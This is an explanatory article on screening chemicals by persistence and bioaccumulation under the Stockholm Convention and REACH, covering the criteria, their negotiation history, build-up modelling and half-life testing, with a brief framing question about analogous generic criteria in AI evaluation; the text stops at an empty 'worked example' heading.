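# Screening chemicals by persistence, bioaccumulation and scale, and whether AI evaluation should use similar generic criteria

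## Background: how chemical rules separate harm, exposure and risk

Governments regulate which chemicals companies may make, sell and release, and on what terms. Most of these rules address one effect at a time. Toxicologists look for a particular harm, such as tumours in rats or deaths among water fleas, and find the dose at which it begins. Officials then try to keep people and wildlife below that dose. A smaller set of rules starts from more general properties. A substance may resist breakdown in the environment (persistence), build up in living things above its level in their surroundings (bioaccumulation), or leave factories and products in very large amounts. These properties are not harms themselves, but they make any harm the substance causes larger, wider or longer-lasting.

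Hazard-agnostic screening means selecting substances for scrutiny or control because they have properties that would amplify any harm, such as persistence and bioaccumulation, without first showing a specific harmful effect. The phrase is not a legal term. The main examples come from two laws. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty adopted in 2001, requires countries to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants (POPs), including the insecticide DDT and the industrial fluids called PCBs. REACH, the European Union's general chemicals regulation of 2006, has one category for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) and another for those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). AI evaluators face a similar choice between testing a system only for particular dangerous abilities and also weighing its autonomy, the scale of its deployment and the irreversibility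 of its effects. Whether chemical law is a useful precedent depends on what the rules require and how well they have worked.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

*Is Persistence a Hazard?* (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026) gives the definition of hazard that regulators use, which is an intrinsic property of a substance that can cause adverse effects, regardless of how or where anyone uses it. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches something it could harm, such as a fish, a child or a field, and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm at the exposure that actually occurs. Cyanide in a sealed drum is a serious hazard but a small risk while the seal holds. Road salt is only weakly toxic, but enough of it in a stream kills freshwater animals.

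The ordinary environmental assessment reduces this to one fraction. An assessor estimates how much of the substance each use releases, and feeds the figure into a model of how it spreads through air, water, soil and sediment. The result is a predicted environmental concentration, or PEC. Separately, laboratories expose test organisms to a range of concentrations and find the highest one without a visible effect. The assessor divides that figure by a safety factor, since wild species may be more sensitive than laboratory ones, and arrives at a predicted no-effect concentration, or PNEC. The last step, as Matthies and Beulke (2017), in *Considerations of temperature in the context of the persistence classification*, describe it, is a division:

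risk ratio = PEC / PNEC

A ratio above 1 signals risk. Suppose the most sensitive test species tolerates 100 micrograms per litre and the safety factor is 50, so the PNEC is 2 micrograms per litre. If the model predicts 0.5 micrograms per litre in a river, the ratio is 0.25 and the substance passes. If sales and releases grow tenfold, the ratio rises to 2.5, and somebody has to cut releases or produce a better estimate.

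### What the ratio misses

This method is sensible for a well-studied substance. It accounts for both potency and dose, and a company can pass by keeping its releases low. Its weakness is that the denominator, the PNEC, is based only on the tests that have been run. If nobody looked for an effect on the immune systems of seals or the brain development of children, that effect cannot lower the PNEC, even if it is real. A safety factor may happen to cover an unknown effect, but nobody can choose the right size for one without knowing what effect it needs to cover.

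Scheringer and Cousins point to PCBs, which looked safe at first because their acute toxicity was low. Their effects on brain development and hormones became known only after the compounds had spread around the world. The other example is PFOA, one of the PFAS, a large family of very durable fluorine compounds. In 2002 the drinking-water guideline for PFOA in West Virginia was 150 micrograms per litre; the US federal limit they cite for 2025 is 4 nanograms per litre, lower by a factor of 37,500. For water containing 15 micrograms per litre, the ratio of concentration to limit would be 0.1 under the state guideline and 3,750 under the federal limit. Part of the drop may come from differences in how the state and federal authorities set limits rather than from new toxicology.

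The numerator also has a less obvious weakness. Matthies and Beulke found that the EU's models for industrial chemicals use the rate of breakdown to calculate concentrations in soil but not in surface water or sediment, although surface water receives almost all of these chemicals. A long half-life therefore does little to raise the predicted concentration in surface water, where it would matter most.

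EU authorities accept that the ratio does not work for some substances. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance document on the submission of data* (January 2026) covers products for removing microbes from meat and other animal foods. In it, the authority holds that the risk from PBT and vPvB substances is too uncertain for anyone to establish a safe concentration in the environment, so there is no PNEC from which to calculate the ratio. The authority asks instead for a separate, hazard-based assessment, in which the assessor compares the substance's own properties with fixed limits, regardless of its intended use, volume of emissions or route into the environment.

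### The criteria

The limits repeatedly use three measurements. A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. The bioconcentration factor (BCF) is the concentration of a substance in an aquatic organism divided by its concentration in the water, once both are steady. It differs from the bioaccumulation factor (BAF), which also counts what the organism takes in with its food (Matthies, Solomon and colleagues, 2016, *The origin and evolution of assessment criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic*). Log Kow measures how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. It is the base-10 logarithm of the concentration in octanol divided by the concentration in water, so a value of 5 means the concentration is 100,000 times higher in octanol.

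The Stockholm Convention's *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria* are in Annex D. The REACH limits are in Annex XIII of the regulation, *Criteria for the Identification of Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic Substances*.

| Property | Stockholm Annex D (POPs) | REACH Annex XIII: PBT | REACH Annex XIII: vPvB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | P: over 60 days (marine) or 40 days (fresh or estuarine) | vP: over 60 days |
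| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | P: over 180 days (marine) or 120 days (fresh or estuarine) | vP: over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | P: over 120 days | vP: over 180 days |
| Bioaccumulation | BCF or BAF over 5,000; failing such data, log Kow over 5 | B: BCF over 2,000 | vB: BCF over 5,000 |
| Long-range transport | Measurements far from the source, monitoring data, or models; half-life in air over 2 days if the chemical travels mainly by air | No criterion | No criterion |
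| Toxicity | Evidence of adverse effects, or data indicating potential for damage; no number | T: long-term no-effect concentration or EC10 below 0.01 mg per litre; or classification as a carcinogen or mutagen (category 1A or 1B), as toxic for reproduction (1A, 1B or 2), or as toxic to specific organs after repeated exposure (1 or 2) | No criterion |

The EC10 in the last row is the concentration that produces a 10 per cent effect in the test. To meet the persistence criterion, a substance needs to exceed only one of the half-lives in its column. The vPvB limits for persistence and bioaccumulation are close to those in Annex D, but the vPvB criteria don't include Annex D's requirements on transport and toxicity.

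Both lists leave more room for judgment than a table suggests. A country proposing a chemical under Annex D may use other evidence to argue that the chemical is persistent enough. The country may meet the bioaccumulation criterion with measurements from wild animals, or by citing high toxicity, which can make up for weak bioaccumulation. Under REACH, assessors weigh all the available evidence and consider a substance's breakdown products. Annex XIII covers only organic substances and organic compounds of metals. It therefore excludes sand, water and nitrogen, whose persistence is a common objection to persistence rules, according to Scheringer and Cousins.

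### Why toxicity does not belong with the amplifiers

The abbreviation PBT sets three letters side by side, and it is easy to read them as three measures of the same kind. They are not. Persistence and bioaccumulation determine how long a substance stays and how much of it ends up in an animal. Toxicity is the injury itself. A PBT finding therefore requires proof of harm, and PBT screening is only partly hazard-agnostic: any of the harms in the toxicity row will do, but the substance must cause one of them. The same holds for POPs, though the Stockholm standard of proof is lower, since data that merely indicate a potential for damage are enough. Only the vPvB category needs no toxicity finding at all. (A newer EU pair for substances that travel easily in water, PMT and vPvM, follows the same pattern.)

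The delegates who drafted Annex D argued over this point. At their first meeting as an expert group, in Bangkok in October 1998, Sweden described a national policy that always treats persistent and bioaccumulative organic substances as a potential threat. Japan worried that, without toxicity data, countries might nominate substances that have no effects. *Summary report, 26–30 October 1998* (1998), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, records both positions. At the group's second meeting, in Vienna, Sweden opposed requiring toxicity data, while the United States and Australia wanted exposure information as well at the screening stage, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 June 1999* (1999). The final text falls between these positions, requiring evidence on toxicity but a comparison with actual or predicted levels only where possible.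 The vPvB category in REACH corresponds to the position that Sweden failed to get into the treaty.

There is also a reason Annex D has numbers for persistence and none for toxicity. *Consideration of possible criteria for identifying further persistent organic pollutants* (1998), a background paper by the UN Environment Programme for the start of the talks, described the other parameters as essentially one-dimensional and toxicity as "multidimensional and multifaceted". Persistence can be measured as a half-life in days, but toxicity may mean dead fish, tumours or infertility, at different doses, and no common scale ranks them. Amplifiers such as persistence are easier to write into a rule because a regulator can measure them without deciding which injuries matter most.

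A vPvB screen is agnostic about a substance's effect, but not about hazard in the regulator's sense, because regulators treat persistence and bioaccumulation as hazard properties themselves. EU law now does this formally. *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2025) describes how PBT and vPvB became hazard classes in the Union's rules on classification and labelling, which manufacturers and importers have had to apply to new substances since 1 May 2025.

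Scheringer and Cousins defend the regulators' usage. They argue that conventional assessment has one category for toxic potency and another for exposure, and that persistence fits neither. Persistence is as intrinsic as toxicity, because it follows from the structure of the molecule, but it acts by making exposure longer, higher and more widespread. They conclude that it is a hazard in its own right. They also write that the concern is persistence combined with adverse effects, not persistence alone, which the term "amplifier" is meant to express.

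### What follows a positive screen

Under the Stockholm Convention a positive screen only opens an inquiry. The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* of its review committee sets out five steps:

1. A country proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the proposal contains the information that Annex D requires.
2. The review committee applies the Annex D criteria.
3. If the chemical meets them, the committee gathers further data and writes a risk profile. It then decides whether the chemical, through long-range transport, is likely to cause significant adverse effects that warrant global action.
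4. If so, the committee studies possible controls together with their social and economic consequences, and makes a recommendation.
5. The Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member countries, decides whether to list the chemical and under which controls.

Governments designate the 31 experts on the committee, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*. A listing in Annex A obliges countries to work towards ending production and use, apart from registered exemptions. Annex B restricts a chemical, and Annex C covers unintended by-products. The conference must take account of scientific uncertainty and decide in a precautionary manner. Amplifiers qualify a chemical for review, but the outcome still depends on the third step, a judgement about likely harm.

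New chemicals are a partial exception, because the Annex D screening criteria guide national action on them directly, without an international risk profile first. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 December 2000* (2000) records that negotiators agreed each country should act to "prevent or regulate" new chemicals with POP characteristics, judged by those criteria.

REACH generally requires a firm that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year to do the first check for PBT and vPvB properties. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) set out the sequence in its *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2008). The firm starts with cheap data. A substance that passes a standard test of ready biodegradability is not persistent. One with a log Kow of 4.5 or less is normally not bioaccumulative, unless it enters organisms by some route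 other than dissolving in fat. If these checks leave doubt, the firm tests persistence first, then bioaccumulation, and then toxicity. ECHA puts toxicity last for animal welfare, since many substances will drop out before anyone has to dose an animal. A substance that shows low toxicity in the early data must still be assessed, because it may be vPvB. A firm may also skip the remaining tests and treat its substance as PBT or vPvB.

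After a positive finding, the firm estimates how much of the substance escapes to air, water and soil during its own operations and every identified use, and works out how people and wildlife come into contact with it. It must then adopt measures that minimise emissions and exposure over the whole life cycle, and recommend such measures to its customers. Because there is no safe level to compare exposure against, the firm cannot calculate a ratio and stop once it falls below 1, so the duty has no set end point.

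Authorities can go further under Article 57 of REACH and identify PBT and vPvB substances as "substances of very high concern". Article 59 sets out the procedure for adding these substances to a candidate list. The EU may then move them to Annex XIV, after which firms need an authorisation to keep using them. *Spatiotemporal Controllability and Environmental Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Gene Drive Organisms*, a paper that looks to chemical law for precedents, quotes the REACH recital that justifies this treatment on the ground that international experience had shown that substances with these properties present a very high concern. The paper describes a stricter rule for pesticides, where the POP, PBT and vPvB criteria act as cut-offs and an active ingredient that meets one of them is not approved.

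A very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) substance can therefore go from first screening to legal control on the basis of those two properties alone, without evidence that it is toxic. The Stockholm procedure does not allow a chemical to be listed without such evidence.

### How governments settled the numbers

Public worry about persistent chemicals dates from the early 1960s, and the first rules from the 1970s. Matthies and Beulke trace how these rules developed. Japan was the first country to regulate PCBs and similar compounds by assessing persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity, though without formal criteria. Canada and the United States, trying to clean up the Great Lakes, introduced half-life as a measure of persistence and set the first threshold, classing a toxic substance as persistent if its half-life in water exceeded eight weeks. In the 1990s a Canadian science group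 reviewed data on a set of notorious pollutants and used its judgement to choose half-life thresholds of six months for water and soil and a year for sediment. The OSPAR convention on the north-east Atlantic chose 50 days for sea water.

A chemical with a half-life of 100 days in water would have been persistent under the Great Lakes and OSPAR definitions but not under the Canadian one. In its 1998 paper, UNEP acknowledged that no clear line separates persistent from non-persistent chemicals, and noted that BCF limits then in use ran from 1,000 to 5,000. UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Criteria Expert Group* (1998) lists the half-life in water as "[2 months] [6 months]" and the log Kow limit as "[4][5]". The square brackets mark values that delegates had not agreed on.

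In Vienna, the EU, Senegal and Greenpeace wanted a half-life threshold of two months, while the United States and Japan wanted six. Denmark and Cuba favoured a log Kow threshold of 4, and Japan and Indonesia favoured 5. The United States also observed that existing test methods had trouble distinguishing a half-life of two months from one of six. A German survey of about 2,000 chemicals found enough data for simple screening but very little on half-lives in water or air.

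Delegates reached the deal on 7 December 2000. India still wanted a half-life of six months and a log Kow of 5. Canada, speaking for several Western countries, offered a half-life of two months, a log Kow of 5 and a statement of concern from the proposing country, and every delegation accepted. The deal combined the stricter half-life with the looser limit on fat solubility. Matthies and Beulke also call the 60-day half-life a compromise with no new science behind it, but they name the BCF of 5,000 as the other part of the compromise. That figure had appeared without brackets in the UN drafts since October 1998, so log Kow seems more likely to have been the concession.

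In 2003, an EU technical guidance document adopted these limits of 60 days for sea water and 180 days for marine sediment, and added stricter limits of 40 days for fresh water and 120 days for freshwater sediment. REACH made the criteria binding in 2006 and added a limit of 120 days for soil.

The limits set by policy had some practical basis. The US Environmental Protection Agency justified a 60-day half-life on the grounds that six halvings fit into a year and leave less than 2 per cent of a single release. The original twelve POPs all have long half-lives in water and soil, in some cases several years, so any of the proposed limits would have covered them. The choice of limit mattered for substances near the line. Matthies and colleagues caution that the criteria rest on laboratory data for one type of chemical, neutral compounds that dissolve poorly in water but well in fat, and that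 some later chemicals of concern do not resemble it.

Chemicals break down more slowly in the cold, yet neither Annex D nor Annex XIII fixes a temperature for the half-life, even though it can decide a borderline case. EU practice has used 20 °C for pesticides and 12 °C for industrial chemicals. Matthies and Beulke convert between temperatures with the standard method, the Arrhenius equation with an activation energy of 65.4 kilojoules per mole. A half-life of 25 days in fresh water at 20 °C then becomes about 53 days at 12 °C. Under a 40-day limit, a substance with this laboratory result would be classed as persistent if it were assessed as an industrial chemical, but not if it were assessed as a pesticide.

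## Persistence: why slow breakdown builds up stock and delays recovery

The legal limits on persistence are half-lives. A substance's half-life determines how much of it accumulates while emissions continue and how long the accumulated stock lasts after emissions end.

### The build-up equation

Van de Meent and Matthies, in *Modelling exposure*, a textbook chapter, compare a chemical in a lake to water in a leaking bucket. The amount in the bucket changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow. Suppose that factories release the chemical at a constant rate E, and that the lake loses it at a rate proportional to the amount present, with a constant k. The mass M in the lake then changes as

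dM/dt = E − kM

At first the lake holds little of the chemical, so losses are small and nearly all of each day's release stays. As M grows, the loss kM grows with it until it equals E, and the stock levels off. The half-life is ln 2 / k, where ln 2 is about 0.693, so the steady-state stock is

M = E / k = E × half-life / ln 2

Doubling either the emissions or the half-life doubles the stock. A release of 1 tonne a day leads to a stock of 2.9 tonnes if the half-life is 2 days, and of 2,900 tonnes if it is 2,000 days (about five and a half years).

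The half-life also sets the pace. In a lake that starts clean,

M(t) = (E / k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

and the gap between the current stock and its final level halves with every half-life. The stock reaches 50 per cent of its final level after one half-life, 75 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after ten. Ten half-lives take 20 days for the short-lived chemical and 55 years for the long-lived one. If releases stop when the stock is M₀, it declines as M₀ × e^(−kt), again halving with every half-life, so it takes another ten half-lives to clear 99.9 per cent.

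This slow approach can make an early measurement misleading. Suppose that after a year of constant releases the concentration is a fifth of the level expected to have no effect. If the half-life is 2 days, the concentration has already levelled off and will stay there. If it is 2,000 days, the stock has reached only 12 per cent of its final level. Even if releases stay constant, the concentration will pass the no-effect level about seven years after they began and end at 1.7 times that level.

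### A model with air, water and soil

The real environment has more than one compartment, and a substance can leave each of them without breaking down. *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019) uses a model with three compartments: the lowest 6,000 metres of the atmosphere, the top 100 metres of the ocean and the top 10 centimetres of soil. Chemicals move between the three and break down in each. They can also drift up into the stratosphere, settle into the deep ocean or be buried in deeper soil, which takes them out of the model without destroying them.

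The team compared four hypothetical chemicals, each released to the air at 100 moles an hour (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules). Two had half-lives of 2 days in every compartment, and two had half-lives of 2,000 days. Within each pair, one chemical had a log Kow of 2 and the other had a log Kow of 8. The chemical with the higher value tends much more strongly to move from water into fat and the organic matter in soil.

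| Chemical | Half-life | Log Kow | Steady-state stock (moles) | Main location | Breakdown (moles per hour) | Other losses (moles per hour) | Time to 99.9% of steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 2 | 6,920 | Air | 99.9 | 0.1 | 20 days |
| B | 2,000 days | 2 | 4.14 million | Air (90%) | 59.8 | 40.2 | 33 years |
| C | 2 days | 8 | 6,940 | Air (99%) | 99.9 | 0.1 | 20 days |
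| D | 2,000 days | 8 | 3.69 million | Soil (72%) | 53.2 | 46.8 | 48.5 years |

If breakdown were the only loss, a half-life 1,000 times longer would give a stock 1,000 times larger, or about 6.9 million moles for chemical B. The model gives smaller increases, about 600-fold for B over A and 530-fold for D over C, because chemicals also leave it for the stratosphere, the deep ocean or deeper soil, and these exits do not slow down when breakdown does. Almost all of chemical A breaks down before it can leave, but B lasts long enough that about 40 per cent of it leaves. Breakdown then has to remove only 59.8 moles of B an hour to balance the emissions, which requires a stock of 4.14 million moles, 59.8 per cent of 6.9 million. The 600-fold figure therefore understates the contamination, because the B that left the model is still in the environment.

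Log Kow mainly affects where a chemical ends up. The concentration of chemical D is 119,000 times that of chemical C in soil, but only 136 times in air. C breaks down in the air before much of it reaches the ground, while D has time to settle and then stays. That is probably also why D takes longer than B to reach steady state, since little apart from breakdown removes it from soil. Both long-lived chemicals still build up to millions of moles over decades, and Cousins and colleagues conclude that the basic problem of high persistence does not depend on how a substance divides between air, water and fat.

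That conclusion depends partly on assuming that each chemical has the same half-life in every medium. The team defends this assumption for compounds such as PFAS, which break down slowly everywhere, but acknowledges that the half-lives of short-lived chemicals often differ between media. A half-life of 2,000 days is not extreme, since the perfluoroalkyl acids, the group of PFAS that includes PFOA, may have half-lives of decades or centuries.

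Build-up is much weaker near the legal limits. Matthies and Beulke simulated applying a pesticide to winter cereals every year. Its half-life in soil was 120 days at 20 °C, exactly the EU limit. Residues levelled off after 6 years in southern Europe, 8 in central Europe and 10 in the colder north. With applications only every third year, almost nothing accumulated from one application to the next, and residues declined to negligible levels within a few years of the last one. A substance just over the limit is therefore a much smaller problem than one with a half-life of several years, although the law may put both in the same class.

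### Overshoot after emissions fall

In their second scenario, Cousins and colleagues let emissions rise steadily to 100 moles an hour in year 10 and then fall steadily to zero in year 20. The concentration of chemical C, which has a 2-day half-life, rose and fell with the emissions. The concentration of chemical D peaked in year 14.5, when emissions had dropped by 45 per cent, and contamination persisted long after year 20.

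The delay follows from the build-up equation, in which the stock grows as long as E is larger than kM, even if E is shrinking. With the same emissions and a half-life of 2,000 days, the one-compartment equation gives a peak at 14.3 years, close to the result of the full model. When emissions end in year 20, the stock is still 71 per cent of its maximum, and it then halves every five and a half years. If a government judged its controls by measured concentrations, they would appear to be failing for more than four years, because the stock would still be growing.

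Perfluoroalkyl acids show a similar pattern. Production grew from 1950 to 2000, and manufacturers began to cut emissions between 2000 and 2002. By 2019, according to Cousins and colleagues, PFOS, one of these acids, had declined in human blood, but no perfluoroalkyl acid had declined consistently in the environment or in wildlife. Acids with nine or more carbon atoms were still increasing in human blood. Overshoot would produce this pattern, but so would continued releases, since the cuts reduced emissions without ending them.

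### Steady re-supply and mere presence

A short-lived substance can also be present at high levels all the time if people release it fast enough. Some drugs and ingredients of personal care products reach rivers every day through sewage, and scientists sometimes call them "pseudo-persistent". In the build-up equation, a chemical with a 2-day half-life has the same steady-state stock as one with a 2,000-day half-life if its emissions are 1,000 times higher, so the level in a single water sample would not show which one breaks down slowly.

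When the releases stop, the short-lived chemical is 99.9 per cent gone in 20 days, while the long-lived one takes 55 years. Cousins and colleagues reject the term "pseudo-persistent" for the short-lived chemical because its high levels come entirely from continuing emissions. Creatures in the river may suffer just as much while the releases last, so a high emission rate is also a concern, but a ban can end exposure to the short-lived chemical within weeks.

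Persistence helps predict how much of a chemical will remain in the future. Cousins and colleagues make this point in reply to another objection, that persistence indicates only that a chemical is present, which does no harm in itself. If a substance has a half-life of 5 years, a quarter of today's stock will still be there in 10 years, whatever anyone decides in the meantime. During that time it can spread far from its source and act together with chemicals that nobody has yet released. This doesn't prove that the substance is harmful, but if a harm comes to light, the exposure causing it will continue for years.

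### Reversibility of exposure

Weir, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the reversibility of exposure in *Biodegradation Rates of Organic Chemicals in a Subtropical River* as the ability of concentrations to fall back towards their former levels after emissions decrease. Clean-up such as incinerating contaminated soil or pumping out and treating groundwater can sometimes speed up the fall, but it takes a lot of energy and is practical only at heavily polluted sites. In the open ocean, the only remedy is to stop emissions and wait for concentrations to fall.

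*Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals* (McLachlan, 2018) argues that the Stockholm Convention screens for persistence mainly because exposure to persistent chemicals is hard to reverse. Persistence also raises concentrations, but McLachlan considers this the weaker reason. Knowledge of a chemical's harmful effects is almost always incomplete, so society needs to be able to end exposure when it discovers a new harm. McLachlan therefore interprets the screen as a way to prevent exposure in remote regions that is hard to reverse and could reach harmful levels. He acknowledges that the treaty does not state this goal, but he finds it implicit in the choice of persistence as a criterion.

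A half-life in one medium can be a poor guide to reversibility. McLachlan's example is D4, a silicone ingredient also used in personal care products. Its half-life in sediment is 242 to 365 days, well over the treaty's limit of six months, so it counts as persistent. But its half-life is about 10 days in air and 4 in water, and most of it evaporates and breaks down in the air. In a simulation that McLachlan reports, Xu and Wania released 1,000 tonnes a year of D4 and, for comparison, the same amount of PCB 180, a classic POP. After 30 years the Arctic held about 200 tonnes of PCB 180 and half a kilogram of D4. When they stopped D4 emissions after 40 years, the amount in the global environment fell about 300-fold in six months. Sediment near places where D4 enters the water recovered more slowly, with a half-life of about a year. McLachlan has received research funding from the silicone industry,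 but the argument is based on published half-lives and a model that others can check.

A better measure for such cases is overall persistence, the average time that a substance lasts before it breaks down, taking all media together. Cousins and colleagues calculate it by dividing the total stock at steady state by the total rate of breakdown. If fᵢ is the share of the stock in medium i, then

overall persistence = 1 / Σ (fᵢ × ln 2 / half-lifeᵢ)

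The formula weights each medium by how much of the chemical it holds. Suppose 99 per cent of a substance is in air, with a half-life of 10 days, and 1 per cent is in sediment, with a half-life of 300 days. Its overall persistence is about 15 days, almost the same as for air alone. When the half-life is the same in every medium, as in the four-chemical model, overall persistence is the half-life divided by ln 2, which is 2,890 days for chemicals B and D.

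The shares depend on both the substance's chemistry and how it enters the environment. Webster, Mackay and Wania pointed this out in *Evaluating environmental persistence* (1998), published the year the treaty's expert group first met, and gave examples of how pass-or-fail limits for single media could misclassify chemicals. The negotiators adopted such limits anyway. They are simpler to apply, since overall persistence requires a model and assumptions about where emissions go.

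### How laboratories measure half-lives

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the standard methods for testing biodegradability. *Testing the biodegradability of difficult compounds*, a 2026 review, describes three tiers of tests. Under REACH, firms begin with the first tier, a cheap test of ready biodegradability. The second tier tests whether microbes can degrade the substance at all. Only the third tier, simulation tests, yields half-lives.

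The OECD's *Test No. 309* is the simulation test for surface water. Technicians add less than 100 micrograms of the substance per litre to flasks of natural water, then keep the flasks dark, supplied with oxygen and in motion, normally for 60 days. They periodically measure the remaining concentration and plot its logarithm against time. If the loss follows the build-up equation, the points fall on a straight line with slope −k, and the half-life is ln 2 / k. The tests for soil and for sediment under water normally last up to 120 and 100 days, according to *Guidance document on the impact of water treatment processes on residues*.

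These periods are short compared with the half-lives that cause most concern. A substance with a half-life of 2,000 days loses about 2 per cent in 60 days, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error. The test can show that the half-life exceeds a 60-day limit but not by how much, so the eventual stock, which is proportional to the half-life, is also unknown. *Explained* (2026), from ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, notes that very high and very low persistence are fairly easy to identify, while results for chemicals in between are scarce and inconsistent.

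Matthies and Beulke report that the vast majority of industrial chemicals have no simulation data. Assessors instead screen them with the cheaper tests or with software that estimates a half-life in water from the molecule's structure. They multiply that half-life by 2 for soil and by 9 for sediment.

### Temperature

Since 2017 the EU has preferred simulation tests at 12 °C, the average temperature of its surface waters, to tests at 20 °C. Sjøholm, Birch and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the Temperature Dependency of Biodegradation Kinetics for 34 Hydrocarbons*, took water from a Danish river at 2.7 °C and from the Danube at 12.5 °C, added a mixture of hydrocarbons and incubated samples at different temperatures. Half of a compound typically took twice as long to break down at 12 °C as at 20 °C, in line with the Arrhenius equation that regulators use to convert results between temperatures.

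However, Tian, Posselt and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Season on Biodegradation Rates in Rivers*, found that most of the compounds they studied did not follow the Arrhenius equation. This is compatible with the Sjøholm result because Sjøholm's team held the initial microbes constant and varied only the temperature, whereas a river's microbial community also changes with the seasons. A temperature conversion that is correct for a flask may therefore be wrong for a river in winter.

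Matthies and Beulke, whose work the chemical company BASF funded, recommend testing at 20 °C. Their practical argument is that a cold test may end before enough of the substance has broken down to estimate its half-life precisely. In their hypothetical example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the half-life is 50 to 75 days at 20 °C and 99 to 242 days at 10 °C. But the warmer test also makes substances look less persistent than they are in most European waters, unless regulators adjust the result or the limit.

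### The medium and the site

A chemical's half-life depends on where it is measured. In *Can Benchmarking Increase the Accuracy of Predicting Biodegradation Rates across Aquatic Ecosystems?*, Tian, Weir and colleagues (2026) used the same modified version of the OECD water test on samples from 38 rivers and other water bodies in Europe and Australia. For a typical chemical, the standard deviation between sites corresponded to a factor of 2.5, about four times the measurement error. A chemical with a half-life of 40 days at an average site could easily have a half-life of 16 days at another and 100 days at a third. The team tried to correct for these differences by measuring a reference chemical at each site, but no single reference reduced the spread much.

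Weir and colleagues checked the modified test against a real river. They measured how quickly each chemical disappeared along 35 kilometres of Gowrie Creek in Queensland, downstream of a sewage works, and compared the rates with those in flasks of water and sediment from the same creek. For 16 chemicals that did not bind strongly to sediment, the two rates were typically within a factor of two of each other. Seven that did bind strongly broke down on average about five times faster in the flasks, so the test could make such chemicals look less persistent than they are. The comparison covers only one river in one month.

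The good agreement for the first group depended on adding 50 times as much sediment as the OECD method allows, because most of the microbes live in the sediment. Weir's team expects that the same chemicals would have much longer half-lives in water without sediment, probably above the regulatory limit, although none of them was persistent in the creek. Whether a substance counts as persistent can therefore depend on how much sediment is in the test flask. This uncertainty matters for borderline substances, but it is too small to account for a difference as large as that between 2 days and 2,000.

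### Breakdown products and bound residues

A chemical that disappears during a test is not necessarily harmless, because its breakdown products may persist. Many PFAS partly degrade in the environment into perfluoroalkyl acids, which hardly break down at all. The EU classed the flame retardant deca-BDE as very persistent because of the products it forms. Tests run below 20 °C can miss such products, which appear later and in smaller amounts in the cold, so regulators still generally ask laboratories to identify them at 20 °C.

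In soil and sediment, part of the substance also ends up in residues that solvents cannot extract. Some of these residues are the original chemical, trapped in particles and able to escape later. Others have bonded chemically to the soil, and some are only carbon that microbes have built into their own cells. A laboratory can measure the total with a radioactive label but cannot easily separate the three. By default, ECHA counts the total as undegraded, an approach it describes as conservative in *Options to address non-extractable residues in regulatory persistence assessment* (2019).

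The choice of which residues to count can change whether a substance exceeds the persistence limits. The Danish EPA's *Non-Extractable Residues and the Change in Persistence Assessment* (2024) compared counting methods for 24 substances. One third exceeded the limits when only the extractable original chemical was counted, and two thirds did when all bound residues were counted as well. *Microbial Transformation of 6‑PPDQ in Surface Water, Water–Sediment, and Soil* (2026) reports tests on 6‑PPDQ, a compound that forms from a tyre additive. The team counted only the trapped residues and found half-lives in water and sediment of 46 to 55 days with oxygen and 140 to 202 days without it. The EU limit for freshwater sediment is 120 days, so whether 6‑PPDQ exceeds it depends on how much oxygen the sediment contains.

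## Bioaccumulation and mobility: how a substance reaches living things

A persistent substance does harm only when it reaches a living thing. Bioaccumulative substances build up in animals' bodies, while mobile ones stay dissolved in water and travel with it into rivers, wells and taps.

### Four measures of build-up

Matthies and colleagues distinguish four measures of build-up. The bioconcentration factor (BCF) and the bioaccumulation factor (BAF), both used in the legal criteria, compare an animal with the water around it, and only the BAF includes uptake from food. The biomagnification and trophic magnification factors compare animals with one another:

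- Biomagnification is an increase from prey to predator. The biomagnification factor (BMF) is the concentration in the predator divided by the concentration in its prey, so a value above 1 means an increase.
- Trophic magnification is the average increase per level over a whole food chain, for example from plankton to polar bears. Researchers plot the logarithm of the concentration against each animal's level and derive the trophic magnification factor (TMF) from the slope.

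For chemicals that collect in fat, researchers compare concentrations per gram of fat. Otherwise a predator could seem to magnify a chemical merely by being fatter than its prey.

### Uptake, elimination and fat

A fish in contaminated water resembles the lake in the build-up equation. It takes in the chemical at a rate proportional to the concentration in the water, Cw, and loses it at a rate proportional to the concentration in its own body, C:

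dC/dt = k₁Cw − k₂C

At steady state the two rates are equal, and

BCF = C / Cw = k₁ / k₂

The loss constant k₂ covers everything that lowers the concentration in the fish: escape through the gills, excretion, breakdown by the fish's enzymes and dilution as the fish grows. A high BCF usually results more from slow loss than from fast uptake.

For neutral compounds (those without an electric charge), fat largely determines how slow the loss is. Such a compound passes through the gills into the blood and dissolves in the fish's fat. It keeps accumulating until the concentration in the fat is so high that as much leaves through the gills as enters. The ratio of fat to water at that point is roughly Kow. If fat makes up 5 per cent of the fish's weight, then

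BCF ≈ 0.05 × Kow

A log Kow of 5 gives an estimated BCF of 5,000, and Annex D of the Stockholm Convention uses both values as limits. A log Kow of 4.5, the value below which REACH normally treats a substance as not bioaccumulative, gives about 1,600, just under the REACH limit of 2,000. These estimates are too high for compounds that fish can break down.

### A worked example

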